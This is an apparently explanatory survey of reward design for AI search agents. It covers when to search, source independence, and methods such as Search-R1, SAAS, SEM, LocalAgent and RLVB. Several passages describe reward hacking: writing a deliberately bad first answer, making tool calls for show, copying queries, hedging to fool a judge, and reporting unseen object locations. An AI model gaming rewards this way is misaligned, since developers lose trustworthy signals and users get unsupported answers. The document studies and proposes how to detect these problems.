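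The record should also distinguish a document that contradicts a claim from one that doesn't mention it. Both produce a "no" in Harness-1, although the recorded reason can show which it was. The agent should correct the claim or investigate further if a document contradicts it, but if the document doesn't mention the claim, the agent should look elsewhere, or leave the claim out if another search isn't worthwhile.

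Jiang and colleagues' results are encouraging, but they concern the whole system. On the Seal-0 questions, Harness-1 found 70.8% of the relevant documents and kept 55.1% in its final selection. GPT-OSS-20B, the model it started from, found 63.2% but kept only 25.0%. Harness-1 improved more at recognizing useful documents than at finding them. Verification may have helped, but the agent also had importance labels, a summary of links between documents and extra training. The scores also do not measure how often the yes-or-no judgments were correct.

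Developers can also reward agents during training for using evidence faithfully. Without such training, they could still instruct an agent to follow this procedure for the most important claims.

### How many sources are enough

One source is enough if it directly settles the claim. NumPy's release notes are better evidence of what its developers removed than many tutorials are. For a claim about what a paper says, the source to read is the paper itself. Running a script is better evidence that it runs than any document.

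When no single source is decisive, agreement between independent sources helps. Suppose a question has two possible answers that seem equally likely at first, and each source is right with probability $r$. If $n$ independent sources agree, the probability that they are right is

$$\frac{r^n}{r^n + (1-r)^n}$$

With $r = 0.9$, this gives:

| What the agent has found | Chance that the answer is right |
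|---|---|
| One source | 90% |
| Two independent sources that agree | 98.8% |
| Three independent sources that agree | 99.9% |
| One source and nine copies of it | 90% |

A copy repeats the original whether the original is right or wrong, so its agreement adds no information. Ten news sites that reprint one agency's story count as one source. If the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the second source copied the first, their agreement raises the probability that the claim is true only to about 94%.

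The number of sources an agent needs depends on the stakes. If it loses $L = 1{,}000$ from a false claim and $A = 20$ from abstaining, it must be 98% sure before it answers, as calculated earlier, so it needs two independent sources. With $L = 100$, it needs to be only 80% sure and can answer after one source, with an expected loss of 10.

A second source can still be worth its cost of 2 in that case. The two would agree 82% of the time, since $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. If they disagreed, the agent would be 50% sure and should abstain. Its expected loss is

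$$2 + 0.82 \times \min(1.2, 20) + 0.18 \times \min(50, 20) \approx 6.6$$

The gain comes from knowing when not to answer, as in the uneven birthday search, since the average chance of being right stays at 90%. A copy would always match the original, so reading it would raise the expected loss from 10 to 12.

Software can detect some copies. Harness-1 removes repeated passages by comparing document identifiers and content fingerprints, mainly so that the agent doesn't waste space on text it has already seen. A fingerprint may miss an article that retells the same story in different words. Two articles that cite the same press release are not independent even if they share no sentences, so the agent can follow their links back to the original report, or check whether both contain the same unusual error or quotation.

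Models may not make this correction without help. Studies reviewed by Pham and colleagues found that models favour claims that appear often, and give more weight to how relevant a page looks than to signs of credibility such as scientific references. An agent could therefore give more weight to a false claim that many sites have copied than to a correction that appears only once, unless it groups the copies before weighing the evidence.

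## Rewarding the decision to check

The simplest way to train a search agent is to use an outcome reward and let the agent learn when searching helps. Other methods penalize searches, estimate which questions need them, or reward the tool call itself.

### Rewarding only the final answer

*Search-R1* (Jin et al., 2025) is the method later researchers most often build on or compare with. The model puts each query or answer in its own pair of tags, and each search adds three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia to the text. The rollout ends when the model answers or reaches a limit on the number of actions.

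A rollout includes retrieved text that the model did not write, and without a correction, training would also teach the model to produce that text. Jin and colleagues avoided this by masking the retrieved text, which means leaving it out of the calculation that updates the model. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.1% on seven sets of questions with masking and 34.3% without it.

The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The training questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, a set whose questions require combining facts from several pages. The table compares *Search-R1* with other ways of using the same 7-billion-parameter model:

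| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answering from memory, no extra training | 18.1% |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 27.6% |
| One automatic search before every answer, no extra training | 30.4% |
| *Search-R1* | 43.1% |

Proximal Policy Optimization gave the best result. The same model reached 35.0% with GRPO. GRPO learned faster, but its rewards sometimes collapsed after many steps.

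An exact-match reward may give a small model too little to learn from. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model three times with each of three rewards. Average accuracy was 27.1% with the exact-match reward, and 30.5% and 30.7% with two rewards that gave partial credit for overlapping words. This is probably because a small model rarely matches the reference exactly, so all the rollouts in a group often score 0 and GRPO gets no training signal from them. The exact-match reward did worst in all three sets of runs, but even if the rewards were equally good, there would be about a one in nine chance of one of them doing worst every time.

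An outcome reward doesn't discourage extra searches, and Jin and colleagues found that their model searched more as training went on. *SAAS* describes a similar experiment in which the agent almost never answered from memory after 50 training steps. Eventually, about half of its searches came after it had found enough evidence.

An outcome reward doesn't always have this effect. In one run with partial credit, Jayadas and colleagues saw tool calls fall from 6.6 to 3.4 per question. Their rollouts had a limit of 8,192 tokens, and an agent that reached the limit before answering scored 0, so the limit probably indirectly penalized long searches.

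### One group of rollouts, worked by hand

Suppose an agent attempts the `numpy.trapz` question four times. Two rollouts search and answer correctly. The other two guess from memory, and one of them is right. The table shows their advantages under GRPO when searching is free and when each search costs 0.1:

| Rollout | Answer | Reward, free search | Advantage | Reward, search costs 0.1 | Advantage |
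|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | Right | 1 | +0.58 | 0.9 | +0.49 |
| Searches | Right | 1 | +0.58 | 0.9 | +0.49 |
| Guesses | Right | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +0.74 |
| Guesses | Wrong | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.72 |

When the reward doesn't penalize searching, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each correct rollout, including the lucky guess, has an advantage of $(1-0.75)/0.433 \approx 0.58$. With a search penalty, the lucky guess gets more credit than the answers the agent looked up.

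Guessing is still discouraged overall, because the wrong guess loses so much. The two guesses average −0.58 without a search penalty and −0.49 with a penalty of 0.1. With the penalty, the average reward is $q - 0.1$ for searching and $p$ for guessing. If a search always leads to the right answer, guessing is better only when memory is right more than 90% of the time.

With a flat penalty for searching, an agent learns the same confidence threshold for every question, whatever the stakes. Since the break-even confidence is $q - c/L$, a flat penalty of 0.1 sets $c/L$ to 0.1 for every question. An agent trained this way would search too often on trivia questions and too rarely on questions about drug doses.

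To fix this, the developer has to make the penalty for searching smaller relative to the reward for a right answer on high-stakes questions. Multiplying every reward on those questions by ten would not work, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would also be ten times larger, so the advantages would stay the same. The question also has to give the model some indication of the stakes, for the same reason that Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty for a wrong answer.

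Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the threshold. If both guesses in the group had been right, the rewards would have been 0.9, 0.9, 1 and 1, and the advantages −1, −1, +1 and +1. A search penalty of 0.001 would have given the same advantages. Groups in which every answer is right therefore push the model away from searching just as strongly when the penalty is tiny. For groups of two searches and two guesses, guessing has the higher average advantage once memory is right about 62% of the time, instead of 90%. The threshold approaches 90% as groups get larger. A variant called Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so its threshold stays at 90% for groups of any size.

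In the *SAAS* experiments, a fixed penalty on tool use led to lower accuracy than an outcome reward alone, and training collapsed around step 250 as searches fell sharply. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training can teach a model to avoid tools entirely. This habit is hard to reverse because, if no rollout in a group searches, the group provides no evidence that searching would have helped.

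### Charging only for needless searches

A better design would charge for a search only when the model could have answered without it. Sathish, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with a method called SVRL. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can process images, on 5,000 questions about pictures. Before training, the model attempted each question once without tools, and the questions it got right received the label "search-free". Leaving aside several other terms, the reward is

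$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \\ 0.1 & \text{if it is right but the agent searched on a search-free question} \\ 1 & \text{if it is right otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The four rollouts above would receive rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 1 and 0 on a search-free question. SVRL uses Dr. GRPO, so their advantages would be −0.2, −0.2, +0.7 and −0.3. On any other question, the three right answers would each have an advantage of +0.25 and the wrong one −0.75, so an agent would not be penalized for a necessary search.

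The label is the weak point because it depends on a single attempt. A question that the model answers correctly half the time has a 50% chance of being marked search-free throughout training. If the model answers correctly with probability $p$ and a search always finds the answer, searching earns an average reward of $1 - 0.9p$ and guessing earns $p$. Guessing therefore earns more once $p$ is above about 0.53. By the decision rule, such a low threshold makes sense only when a false claim is about twice as bad as having to search.

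In the tests, however, the version with the search-free rule searched as often as the baseline on one test set (80.3% of questions) and more often on another (85.8%, compared with 59.7%). Accuracy rose from 56.4% to 59.9% on the first set and from 55.1% to 57.0% on the second, though the two versions also used different training algorithms. A version that also learned to judge its search results reached 64.2% and 64.1% accuracy while searching on about 60% of questions in each set.

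*SAAS* uses more attempts for each label and updates the labels during training. For every question, the model produces one group of rollouts with search turned off and another with search turned on. Let $N$ be the number of searches in a rollout, $N_{\min}$ the fewest searches in any correct rollout from the group with search, and $\alpha$ the charge per search. The charge depends on the results:

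| Result for the question | Charge on a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Right often enough without search | $\alpha N$ |
| Never right without search, but sometimes right with it | $\alpha \max(0,\ N - N_{\min})$ |
| Anything else | None |

The model first trains without a penalty so that it can learn to use the search tool, and the penalty begins when accuracy on a validation set stops improving. Updating the labels matters because the share of questions the model could answer from memory rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

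The table compares *SAAS* with *Search-R1* and HiPRAG, a method that rewards individual search steps, on seven sets of questions:

| Method | Accuracy, 3B model | Searches per question | Accuracy, 7B model | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 41.2% | 1.47 | 42.9% | 1.25 |
| HiPRAG | 43.6% | 1.89 | 49.8% | 2.19 |
| SAAS | 45.8% | 1.13 | 48.7% | 0.97 |

For the larger model, HiPRAG was slightly more accurate but made more than twice as many searches. On Natural Questions alone, it led by 56.0% to 47.8%, so searching less reduced accuracy more on some kinds of question.

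Luck can also distort $N_{\min}$. If one rollout guesses the right answer without searching, $N_{\min}$ becomes 0 and every search by the other rollouts counts as needless, even though the model failed every time search was off. *CARE-PO* (2026) points out a related problem with OTC, an earlier method whose reward combines correctness with tool efficiency. OTC also uses the fewest calls in any correct rollout as its standard, and this number drifts as the model changes.

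Evidence on OTC is mixed. *ToolSciVer* (2026) added OTC's efficiency term to an agent that checks scientific claims against charts and other material. Calls fell from 1.05 to 0.74 per example, and accuracy rose by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two test sets. *AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a competing method for mathematics, reports that OTC loses accuracy, in one case by 14.2%. It limited OTC to three tool calls and its own method to one, so the settings differed.

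### Asking for an answer before the search

Another way to find out whether a search is necessary is to have the model answer first. Sha, Cui and Wang (2025), in *SEM*, had the model write a preliminary answer $a_1$, after which it could stop or search and write a second answer $a_2$. For correctly formatted responses, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} F_1(a_1) & \text{if } a_1 \text{ is good enough and the model stops} \\ 0 & \text{if } a_1 \text{ is good enough but the model searches anyway} \\ F_1(a_2) & \text{if } a_1 \text{ is not good enough and the model searches} \end{cases}$$

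where $F_1$ measures how many words an answer shares with the reference, from 0 to 1. A poor first answer with no search earns nothing.

Half of the training questions came from MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts and mostly need a search. The other half came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice examination questions that models can usually answer from memory. After only 200 training steps, the models searched on these shares of questions:

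| Model | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | MMLU | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.4% | 97.5% | 1.8% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97.1% | 98.8% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The model could get this result by recognizing the type of question rather than by judging whether it needs to search. It might have learned to search when a question is open-ended and about a person or place, and not when it is multiple-choice or mathematical. A better test would ask about both familiar and obscure facts in the same format.

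Accuracy also did not improve on every benchmark. On MuSiQue, the 7B model gave the exact reference answer to 15.6% of questions, about twice the 7.2% from ordinary retrieval. On GSM8K, it scored 71.8%, below the 82.6% that a model trained with *ReSearch* scored without ever searching. The *ReSearch* models were poor baselines on the search questions because their training had gone wrong and the 7B version had almost stopped searching.

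The reward has a loophole. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time from memory and 95% of the time after a search:

| Strategy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Give its best first answer and stop | 0.60 |
| Give its best first answer and then search | 0.38 |
| Give a bad first answer on purpose and then search | 0.95 |

A model that gives an honest first answer and then searches does badly because it earns nothing whenever that answer was right. If it instead writes "unknown" as its first answer, it can search without risking a penalty, and the reward becomes an ordinary outcome reward. The low search rate on MMLU suggests that the models did not do this on questions they knew. They nearly always searched on MuSiQue, so the search rate there doesn't indicate whether their first answers were honest attempts.

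### Rewarding confident queries

*Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's confidence in its search queries instead of a label for each question. Its method, β-GRPO, finds the lowest probability the model gave to any token in its queries. The reward is 1 if the answer is correct and either this probability is above a threshold $\beta$ or the agent did not search. Otherwise, the reward is 0.

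They chose this rule because rollouts with more confident queries were often more accurate in *Search-R1* models. They started from a 3-billion-parameter *Search-R1* model because training from scratch with this reward had not taught a model to search usefully. With the threshold $\beta$ set to 0.4, further training gave an average accuracy of 34.4% on seven question sets, compared with 30.9% with the ordinary reward. Thresholds of 0.2 and 0.6 gave 34.1% and 33.6%, so the exact value mattered little.

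To measure needless searches, the researchers asked the model to answer each search query from memory. It succeeded on 21.1% after ordinary training and 19.9% after β-GRPO. The error rate in steps without a search fell more, from 42.0% to 34.7%. The researchers count these errors as missed searches, but some may have been reasoning mistakes that no search would have prevented.

A model's confidence in its query is different from its need to search. Suppose the first search in the worked group had a good query with one unlikely word, which had a probability of 0.3. The four rewards would be 0, 1, 1 and 0, so a checked and correct answer would get the same advantage as a wrong guess. The confidence test wouldn't apply to the lucky guess, because it has no query.

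The easiest way to write a confident query is to copy the question. In an example from the paper, the agent copied a question about a Brazilian football club word for word, with a confidence of 0.99, and the query worked. But a question that takes several steps often needs a second query about something the agent has just read, and copying the question again wouldn't help.

### Paying for the tool call

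A developer can also reward the tool call directly. In *LocalAgent*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B to decide whether images show the same physical object, such as a particular pair of earphones. The agent can answer immediately or send part of each image to a tool that compares the details.

Before training, the researchers tested the model on each example with and without the tool's output, and they used the results to assign labels. The tool reward depends on the label:

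| Label | How an example gets it | Agent makes a valid call | Agent makes no call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Right only with the tool | Positive | Negative |
| No | Right without the tool | Small negative | Positive |
| Uncertainty | Taken from both of the other groups | Smaller positive | Zero |

The researchers moved some examples from the other two groups into "Uncertainty" so that the model would not learn too rigid a rule. The label therefore doesn't identify borderline examples, despite its name. Failed, repeated and badly formatted calls earn the lowest tool reward whatever the label.

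The total reward is the sum of a reward for a correct answer, the tool reward and a format reward. When the answer is wrong, the tool and format rewards together can add at most 0.06 and subtract at most 0.12, which limits how much an agent can gain from them without answering correctly.

The cap has less effect than one might expect from these small numbers. If all four rollouts in a group are wrong, with two earning +0.06 for calling the tool and two losing 0.12 for not calling it, ordinary GRPO turns those rewards into advantages of +1 and −1. The cap keeps a wrong answer from scoring as high as a right one, but in a group with no right answers, the tool reward alone determines the advantages. This may help on hard examples. Removing the tool rewards and penalties from wrong answers lowered average accuracy from 80.7% to 79.5%, while raising the limits to 0.10 and 0.20 lowered it to 77.1%.

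*LocalAgent* used the tool on only 12.1% of the test questions and reached 80.7% accuracy, compared with 75.8% for the same model trained without a tool. When the researchers removed the labels from the reward, the agent used the tool on 30.7% of questions and its accuracy fell to 79.4%.

The agent's choices about when to call the tool were better than random but far from ideal. When comparing two images, it called the tool on 11.3% of the questions that the original model had got wrong and 6.8% of those it had got right. On multiple-choice questions, the figures were 22.6% and 13.7%, so in both cases the agent answered most of the difficult questions without checking, although the tool would not have helped with all of them. On the test set most similar to its training data, *LocalAgent* scored 74.5%, below the original model's 82.9%. The version trained without a tool also fell, to 76.5%,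 so most of the loss came from something other than the tool reward.

None of these rewards gives credit for saying "I don't know". A developer who also wants the agent to abstain when appropriate would have to add a reward for abstention, such as those tested in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*.

### How the training questions teach a habit

The choice of training questions can lead an agent to search even if the reward has no term for searching. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model in *Search-R1* could answer only 13.4% of Natural Questions and 18.3% of HotpotQA questions from memory. Searching nearly always helps on questions like these, so the agent has little reason to learn when it could answer without searching.

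*SearchArt* (2026), from a team at Huawei Cloud, selects for difficult questions. The team generates questions from the web and has a model attempt each one several times without tools. A question advances to the next stage only if every attempt fails. With four attempts, a question the model gets right 80% of the time would have less than a 0.2% chance of advancing.

Two later steps reinforce the habit. The team removes example rollouts with fewer than three turns, and a term in the reward depends on how many turns the agent takes. With a limit of 100 turns, the term has these values:

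| Turns taken | Turn reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.99 |
| 5 | −0.75 |
| 15 | 0.50 |
| 20 to 70 | 1.00 |
| 90 | −0.25 |

An agent that answered an easy question at once would therefore lose almost as much as possible on this term. This suits *SearchArt*, which aims to train agents for long investigations. On BrowseComp, a test of questions whose answers are hard to find online, training raised the score of a 27-billion-parameter model from 61.0 to 70.1. But training on such questions gives the model no practice in answering without searching, so without further training it would probably search needlessly on everyday questions.

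Training on a mix of questions that do and don't need a search rewards the agent for telling them apart. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each search subtracts 0.1. If half the questions need a search and the agent can always answer the other half correctly from memory, always searching earns 0.90 on average, while searching only when necessary earns 0.95. If every question needs a search, both strategies earn 0.90, so the agent gains nothing from learning when to search. Even with the mix, the gain is only 0.05, which helps explain why researchers add labels or larger penalties.

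*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) includes tasks in which the agent should not call a tool. On these tasks, the agent receives a reward of 1 if it makes no calls and 0 otherwise. As with *SEM*, these tasks should look like the ones that need a tool, or the agent may learn to recognize the format instead of judging what it knows.

### Tool calls made for show

A *tool call made for show* is one that the agent makes to earn a reward, without using the result. Rewards for tool calls or queries are the most likely to cause this. Sathish and colleagues saw it when they rewarded good search queries without also discouraging unnecessary searches. The agent searched on 97.6% of questions in one test set and 98.0% in the other, even though the query reward counted only when the final answer was correct. On questions it could already answer, the agent could earn the query reward by searching and then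 giving the answer it would have given anyway.

*Synthesize and Reward* describes a similar incentive. If an agent earns a reward for each call that matches one in a reference solution, making more calls increases its chance of a match. The paper therefore subtracts a penalty of

$$\alpha \cdot \frac{\max(0,\ n - B)}{B}$$

where $n$ is the number of calls and $B$ is a budget that grows with the length of the reference solution. The penalty starts only above the budget, so an agent can still make unnecessary calls below it.

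An agent can exploit other parts of a reward too. Sathish and colleagues used a language model to judge correctness during training, but returned to exact matching after the agent's answers became longer and hedged between several possibilities, which the judge sometimes accepted. One reward that Jayadas and colleagues tested gave 0.1 for a well-formatted answer even if it was wrong. In one set of runs, training with this reward produced the highest training reward but the lowest rate of exact matches, at 20.5%. A rising training reward is therefore weak evidence that an agent is improving.

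Developers can look for these problems in the logs of training rollouts. Researchers have observed the effects in the first two rows of this table, and the others are possibilities that follow from how the rewards work:

| Reward | How an agent could exploit it | What the logs would show |
|---|---|---|
| Flat search cost | Guesses on questions that need a search | Searches and accuracy fall together |
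| Payment for good queries | Searches on every question | The search rate nears 100% with little gain in accuracy |
| SEM | Writes a bad first answer and then searches | First answers are worse than the model's answers with search turned off |
| β-GRPO | Copies the question into its query | Queries increasingly repeat the question, even after the first search |
| SVRL | Guesses on questions that resemble easy ones | Wrong answers without a search become more common |
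| LocalAgent | Calls the tool and ignores the result | The agent keeps its answer when the tool contradicts it |
| SearchArt's turn reward | Adds searches to reach the minimum for full reward | Many rollouts stop at about 20% of the turn limit, with repetitive queries |

*SearchArt* compared tool use in successful and unsuccessful rollouts and found that many rollouts that ran out of space had made repetitive searches that found little. It added a penalty for this behaviour. Discarding the long rollouts instead would also have removed useful examples of long investigations.

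Many worthwhile checks only confirm what the agent already believed, so an unchanged answer doesn't necessarily mean the agent ignored the result. A better way to find out is to take some logged rollouts, replace a tool result with one that contradicts the agent's answer, and let the model continue from there. If a test run now reports two failures and the agent still writes "the tests pass", it is not using the result. This works best for facts the agent can't know from memory, because an agent that is sure of the capital of France would be right to distrust a page that names another city.

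## Rewarding answers that rest on evidence

None of the rewards in the previous section depends on whether the agent had seen enough evidence to justify its answer, so a lucky guess can earn the full reward. A developer can address this by basing the reward on the evidence the agent had when it answered.

### The cups task

Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, do this with Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Beliefs (RLVB). In one of their tasks, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. On each turn the agent either lifts a cup or ends the game by naming one. If it has found a green cylinder under cup 1 and nothing under cup 3, the red cylinder is equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4.

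| Next action | Outcome reward if the cylinder is under cup 2 | Outcome reward if it is under cup 4 | RLVB reward in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift cup 2 or cup 4 | Depends on the final answer | Depends on the final answer | 0.00 |
| Name cup 2 | 1 | 0 | −7.42 |
| Name cup 4 | 0 | 1 | −7.42 |

When two cups remain, RLVB penalizes naming either one by the same amount, whether or not the guess is right. Once the agent lifts one of them, it knows where the cylinder is and can answer without a penalty.

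Even if the judge knew the answer, an honest statement of uncertainty would score no better on average than a guess if the judge graded the agent's stated belief by the share of true claims. The honest "cup 2 or cup 4" would get one half, while the guess "cup 4" would get 1 or 0 depending on luck.

### The exact posterior and the teacher

RLVB can score actions this way because the simulator knows the rules that connect the hidden answer to what the agent sees. It uses them to calculate the *exact posterior*, the probability of each possible answer given the evidence so far. If $p_0(\theta)$ is the probability of answer $\theta$ before the game starts, and $o_s$ is what the agent saw after action $s$, then

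$$b(\theta) \propto p_0(\theta) \prod_s P(o_s \mid \theta,\ a_1, \dots, a_s)$$

where $a_1, \dots, a_s$ are the actions up to that point. In the cups task, each cup starts at 1/4. Finding no red cylinder under cups 1 and 3 rules them out and leaves 1/2 for each of the others.

A program called the *teacher* then works out the value of each possible action. The value of giving answer $y$ on turn $t$ is

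$$\log\big(c(t)\,\varphi\,b(y)\big)$$

where $c(t)$ is a discount that shrinks slightly with every turn, and $\varphi$ corrects for how often the agent itself names a less likely answer than it should. The value of looking for more evidence is the average, over everything the agent might see, of the best value available afterwards. This is a form of the optimal stopping problem described earlier. With two cups left, answering now has a value of about $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$. Lifting a cup makes the next answer certain, so its value is close to 0.

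The teacher converts these values into a probability for each action, strongly favouring the better ones. The agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability of the action it chose. A reward of −7.42 means the teacher would name cup 4 only about six times in 10,000.

The logarithm gives the agent credit for partial progress, because each halving of the possible answers adds the same amount. One MineSweeper board in the study had 1,947,792 possible arrangements of mines. With so many possibilities, a teacher that scored moves only by the chance of being right would score them almost equally until near the end.

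RLVB samples several possible turns at the same point in a game and compares them, whereas GRPO compares whole rollouts. If the agent samples two lifts and two guesses in the cups task, each lift scores 4.95 above the average of the other three turns, and each guess scores 4.95 below. A lift therefore gets the same credit whether the agent later wins or loses the game.

### What the training changed

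Sin and colleagues trained three models that can process images, each with 4 billion to 8 billion parameters, on HiddenGames, a set of tasks that includes MineSweeper, finding a key in a maze, and three tabletop tasks like the cups. They then tested the models on new HiddenGames levels and on two benchmarks the models had not seen in training. In Pro-Worlds, the agent moves a small window over a large picture and has to identify what the picture shows. In RoboQuest, it searches simulated kitchens and inspects or weighs objects.

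The table shows average accuracy for the three models:

| Training | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 17.4% | 34.7% |
| Outcome reward, with GRPO | 26.8% | 15.1% | 32.0% |
| Outcome reward plus a judge that knows the answer | 30.9% | 20.4% | 49.1% |
| RLVB | 38.6% | 30.2% | 59.3% |

The outcome reward had little effect, partly because after 50 updates GRPO still got no training signal from 19% to 53% of the groups, depending on the model. The judge also scored the agents' written beliefs at each turn, which took more computing time than RLVB and required about 12,600 calls to another model.

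The researchers counted the evidence as sufficient when the most likely answer had a posterior probability of at least 95%. RoboQuest has no exact posterior, so the agent had to meet all of the task's evidence requirements instead. Answers given on sufficient evidence rose from 8% to 51% of attempts on HiddenGames, from 0.4% to 12% on Pro-Worlds and from 36% to 74% on RoboQuest.

The next table shows how attempts ended across the three benchmarks, averaged over the three models:

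| Result | No training | Outcome reward, with GRPO | RLVB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with enough evidence | 13.5% | 14.0% | 36.8% |
| Right, without enough evidence (lucky guess) | 11.0% | 11.0% | 8.1% |
| Wrong, without enough evidence | 68.9% | 70.8% | 32.4% |
| Wrong, despite enough evidence | 2.6% | 3.3% | 12.8% |
| No answer | 3.9% | 0.9% | 9.7% |

Lucky guesses made up 45% of the right answers before training and 18% after RLVB. But the share of attempts in which the agent answered wrongly despite having enough evidence rose about fivefold.

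To find the source of the improvement, Sin and colleagues split it into two parts. If $f(e)$ is the share of attempts in which the agent answers with an amount of evidence $e$, and $a(e)$ is the accuracy of those answers, the total gain is

$$\sum_e \Delta f(e)\,\bar a(e) + \sum_e \Delta a(e)\,\bar f(e)$$

where $\Delta$ is the change from the untrained model and a bar means the average of the two models. The left-hand sum is the gain from answering with more evidence, and the right-hand sum is the gain from answering better with the same evidence. They came to +26.7 and −8.5 percentage points on HiddenGames, +15.8 and −2.8 on Pro-Worlds, and +31.8 and +0.3 on RoboQuest. The whole improvement therefore came from gathering more evidence before answering, and none of it from using the evidence better.

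### Agents that ignore their own stated beliefs

Before each action, the agent writes a line listing the answers it considers possible, such as "Possible: cups 2, 4". Its instructions are to answer only once the evidence identifies the answer. Untrained models still answered on 3% to 68% of the turns when the evidence was insufficient and their own line listed several answers, depending on the model and benchmark. In one game, an untrained model wrote that a pink cylinder was under cup 2 or 3 without having lifted any cups, then named cup 3, when the cylinder was under cup 1.

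After RLVB, the rate was 0.1% to 2.2%. This resembles what Cheng, Fan and colleagues found with probes, that models failed to act on information readable from their activations. The trained models mainly learned to keep looking while their own list was still open. Their lists were not consistently more accurate than before training, and each action added about as much evidence as an untrained model's.

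The reward does not depend on what the line says, but training still changes how the agent uses the line, because each update makes the whole turn, both the line and the action, more or less likely. Rewarding accurate lines as well did not improve accuracy. It taught one model to answer almost every time its line named a single answer, both when the evidence allowed only one (98% of turns) and when it still allowed several (95%). With the standard RLVB reward, the same model answered on 66% and 32% of those turns, respectively.

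A simpler fix would be to have the surrounding software reject the agent's first answer and ask it to check whether its evidence is sufficient. Sin and colleagues tried this on the untrained models. Accuracy rose by 6.1 to 11.3 percentage points on RoboQuest but changed by at most 1.9 points on the other two benchmarks.

The software can't read the observations, so it gives the same request to an agent with plenty of evidence and one with none. On the tabletop tasks, the models took another look after only 2% to 17% of these requests and otherwise repeated their answer. On Pro-Worlds, one model continued 83% of the time, but only 5% of its further moves added evidence. On RoboQuest, the models continued more than a third of the time, and over a quarter of their extra steps were useful. A request to look again adds little overhead, so it seems worth trying wherever another look is likely to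 reveal something.

### Checking by observation

A robot can't know from memory which drawer holds a bottle, just as a coding agent can't know from memory whether the tests pass. The robot's chance of being right depends on where it looks and how well it interprets what it sees.

RoboQuest shows what can happen when such an agent stops too soon. In one test, even a trained agent spent 29 steps looking for three objects, 13 of them on invalid actions, and saw only one object. It then reported locations for the two it hadn't seen.

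Still, training on puzzles carried over to the kitchens. RLVB raised the average number of evidence-gathering steps per task from 4.4 to 9.4, and accuracy rose by about 25 points. But the agents read text descriptions of the kitchens, and scripted programs carried out the actions they chose. The experiment therefore tested how well agents decide when to look again, but not whether they could operate a real robot with cameras and unreliable sensors.

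Errors in perception were a problem even in the simple tabletop tasks. In one game, a trained agent lifted three cups correctly and then found the orange cylinder under the fourth. It misread the colour as yellow, ruled out that cup and chose the fifth. When they answered with enough evidence on these tasks, one trained model was right 87% of the time, but the other two were right only 56% and 52% of the time.

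Looking again does not necessarily catch such a mistake. When trained agents had narrowed their list to one answer but took another step, most often to test it, they corrected wrong answers about as often as they abandoned right ones. A second look by the same model at the same object is not independent evidence. A different camera angle or another kind of sensor would probably help more.

### Endless checking

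The RLVB reward strongly discourages missed checks but does little to discourage needless ones. The penalty for answering too early in the cups example is 7.42, while the penalty for a step that adds no evidence is only about 0.2 in most tasks.

One model learned to delay answering by turning in place in the maze. The researchers tested rules that made the teacher reject steps expected to reveal nothing. With these rules, the share of useful steps on HiddenGames rose from 21% to 28%, but only one of the three changes in accuracy was statistically significant, a 2.9-point rise on RoboQuest.

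The problem was worse in a version that played new games before every update. It failed to answer in half of the HiddenGames tasks that required an answer, compared with 18% for the standard version. In one tabletop task, it gave no answer in 55 of 100 games, though all 100 provided sufficient evidence. In the maze, it usually ran out of turns with three rooms still possible. None of these agents could abstain, so an agent that was rightly unsure had no good way to finish.

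The main limit is that the simulator needs the probability of each answer at the start and the probability of each observation if that answer were true. A developer can calculate both for a puzzle but not for the live web. Methods for search agents therefore rely on substitutes, such as judging how the agent uses what it finds.

### Faithful reasoning

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, define three measures of *faithfulness*, which is how well each part of a search agent's attempt follows from the part before it:

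- *Think-Search faithfulness*: the search query follows from a gap in knowledge that the agent has just identified.
- *Information-Think faithfulness*: the agent's reasoning after a search makes proper use of what the search returned.
- *Think-Answer faithfulness*: the agent's last piece of reasoning supports its final answer.

Language models judge the first two. For short answers, a program measures the third by checking whether the answer appears word for word in the last piece of reasoning.

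High accuracy does not guarantee faithfulness. The table compares two versions of *Search-R1* on Natural Questions, one trained with an outcome reward alone and one with an added reward for correct formatting:

| Measure | Outcome reward | With a format reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 48.8% |
| Think-Search | 93.5% | 90.6% |
| Information-Think | 68.5% | 24.1% |
| Think-Answer | 80.8% | 3.2% |

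The version with the format reward often ran one search after another without discussing the results, until it reached the search limit and had to answer. In one case, it wrote that it still needed to find out who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, then answered "Wilhelm Röntgen". The answer is right but presumably came from memory, and the searches contributed nothing the user could check.

Xu and colleagues added faithfulness to the training reward:

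$$r = r_{\text{correct}} + 0.05\,r_{\text{info-think}} + 0.02\,r_{\text{think-answer}}$$

They left out Think-Search faithfulness because the models already did well on it. Having a large model judge every rollout would have been too slow, so they trained a smaller one on 24,000 examples that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had labelled. It agreed with one of the researchers on 91 of 100 examples.

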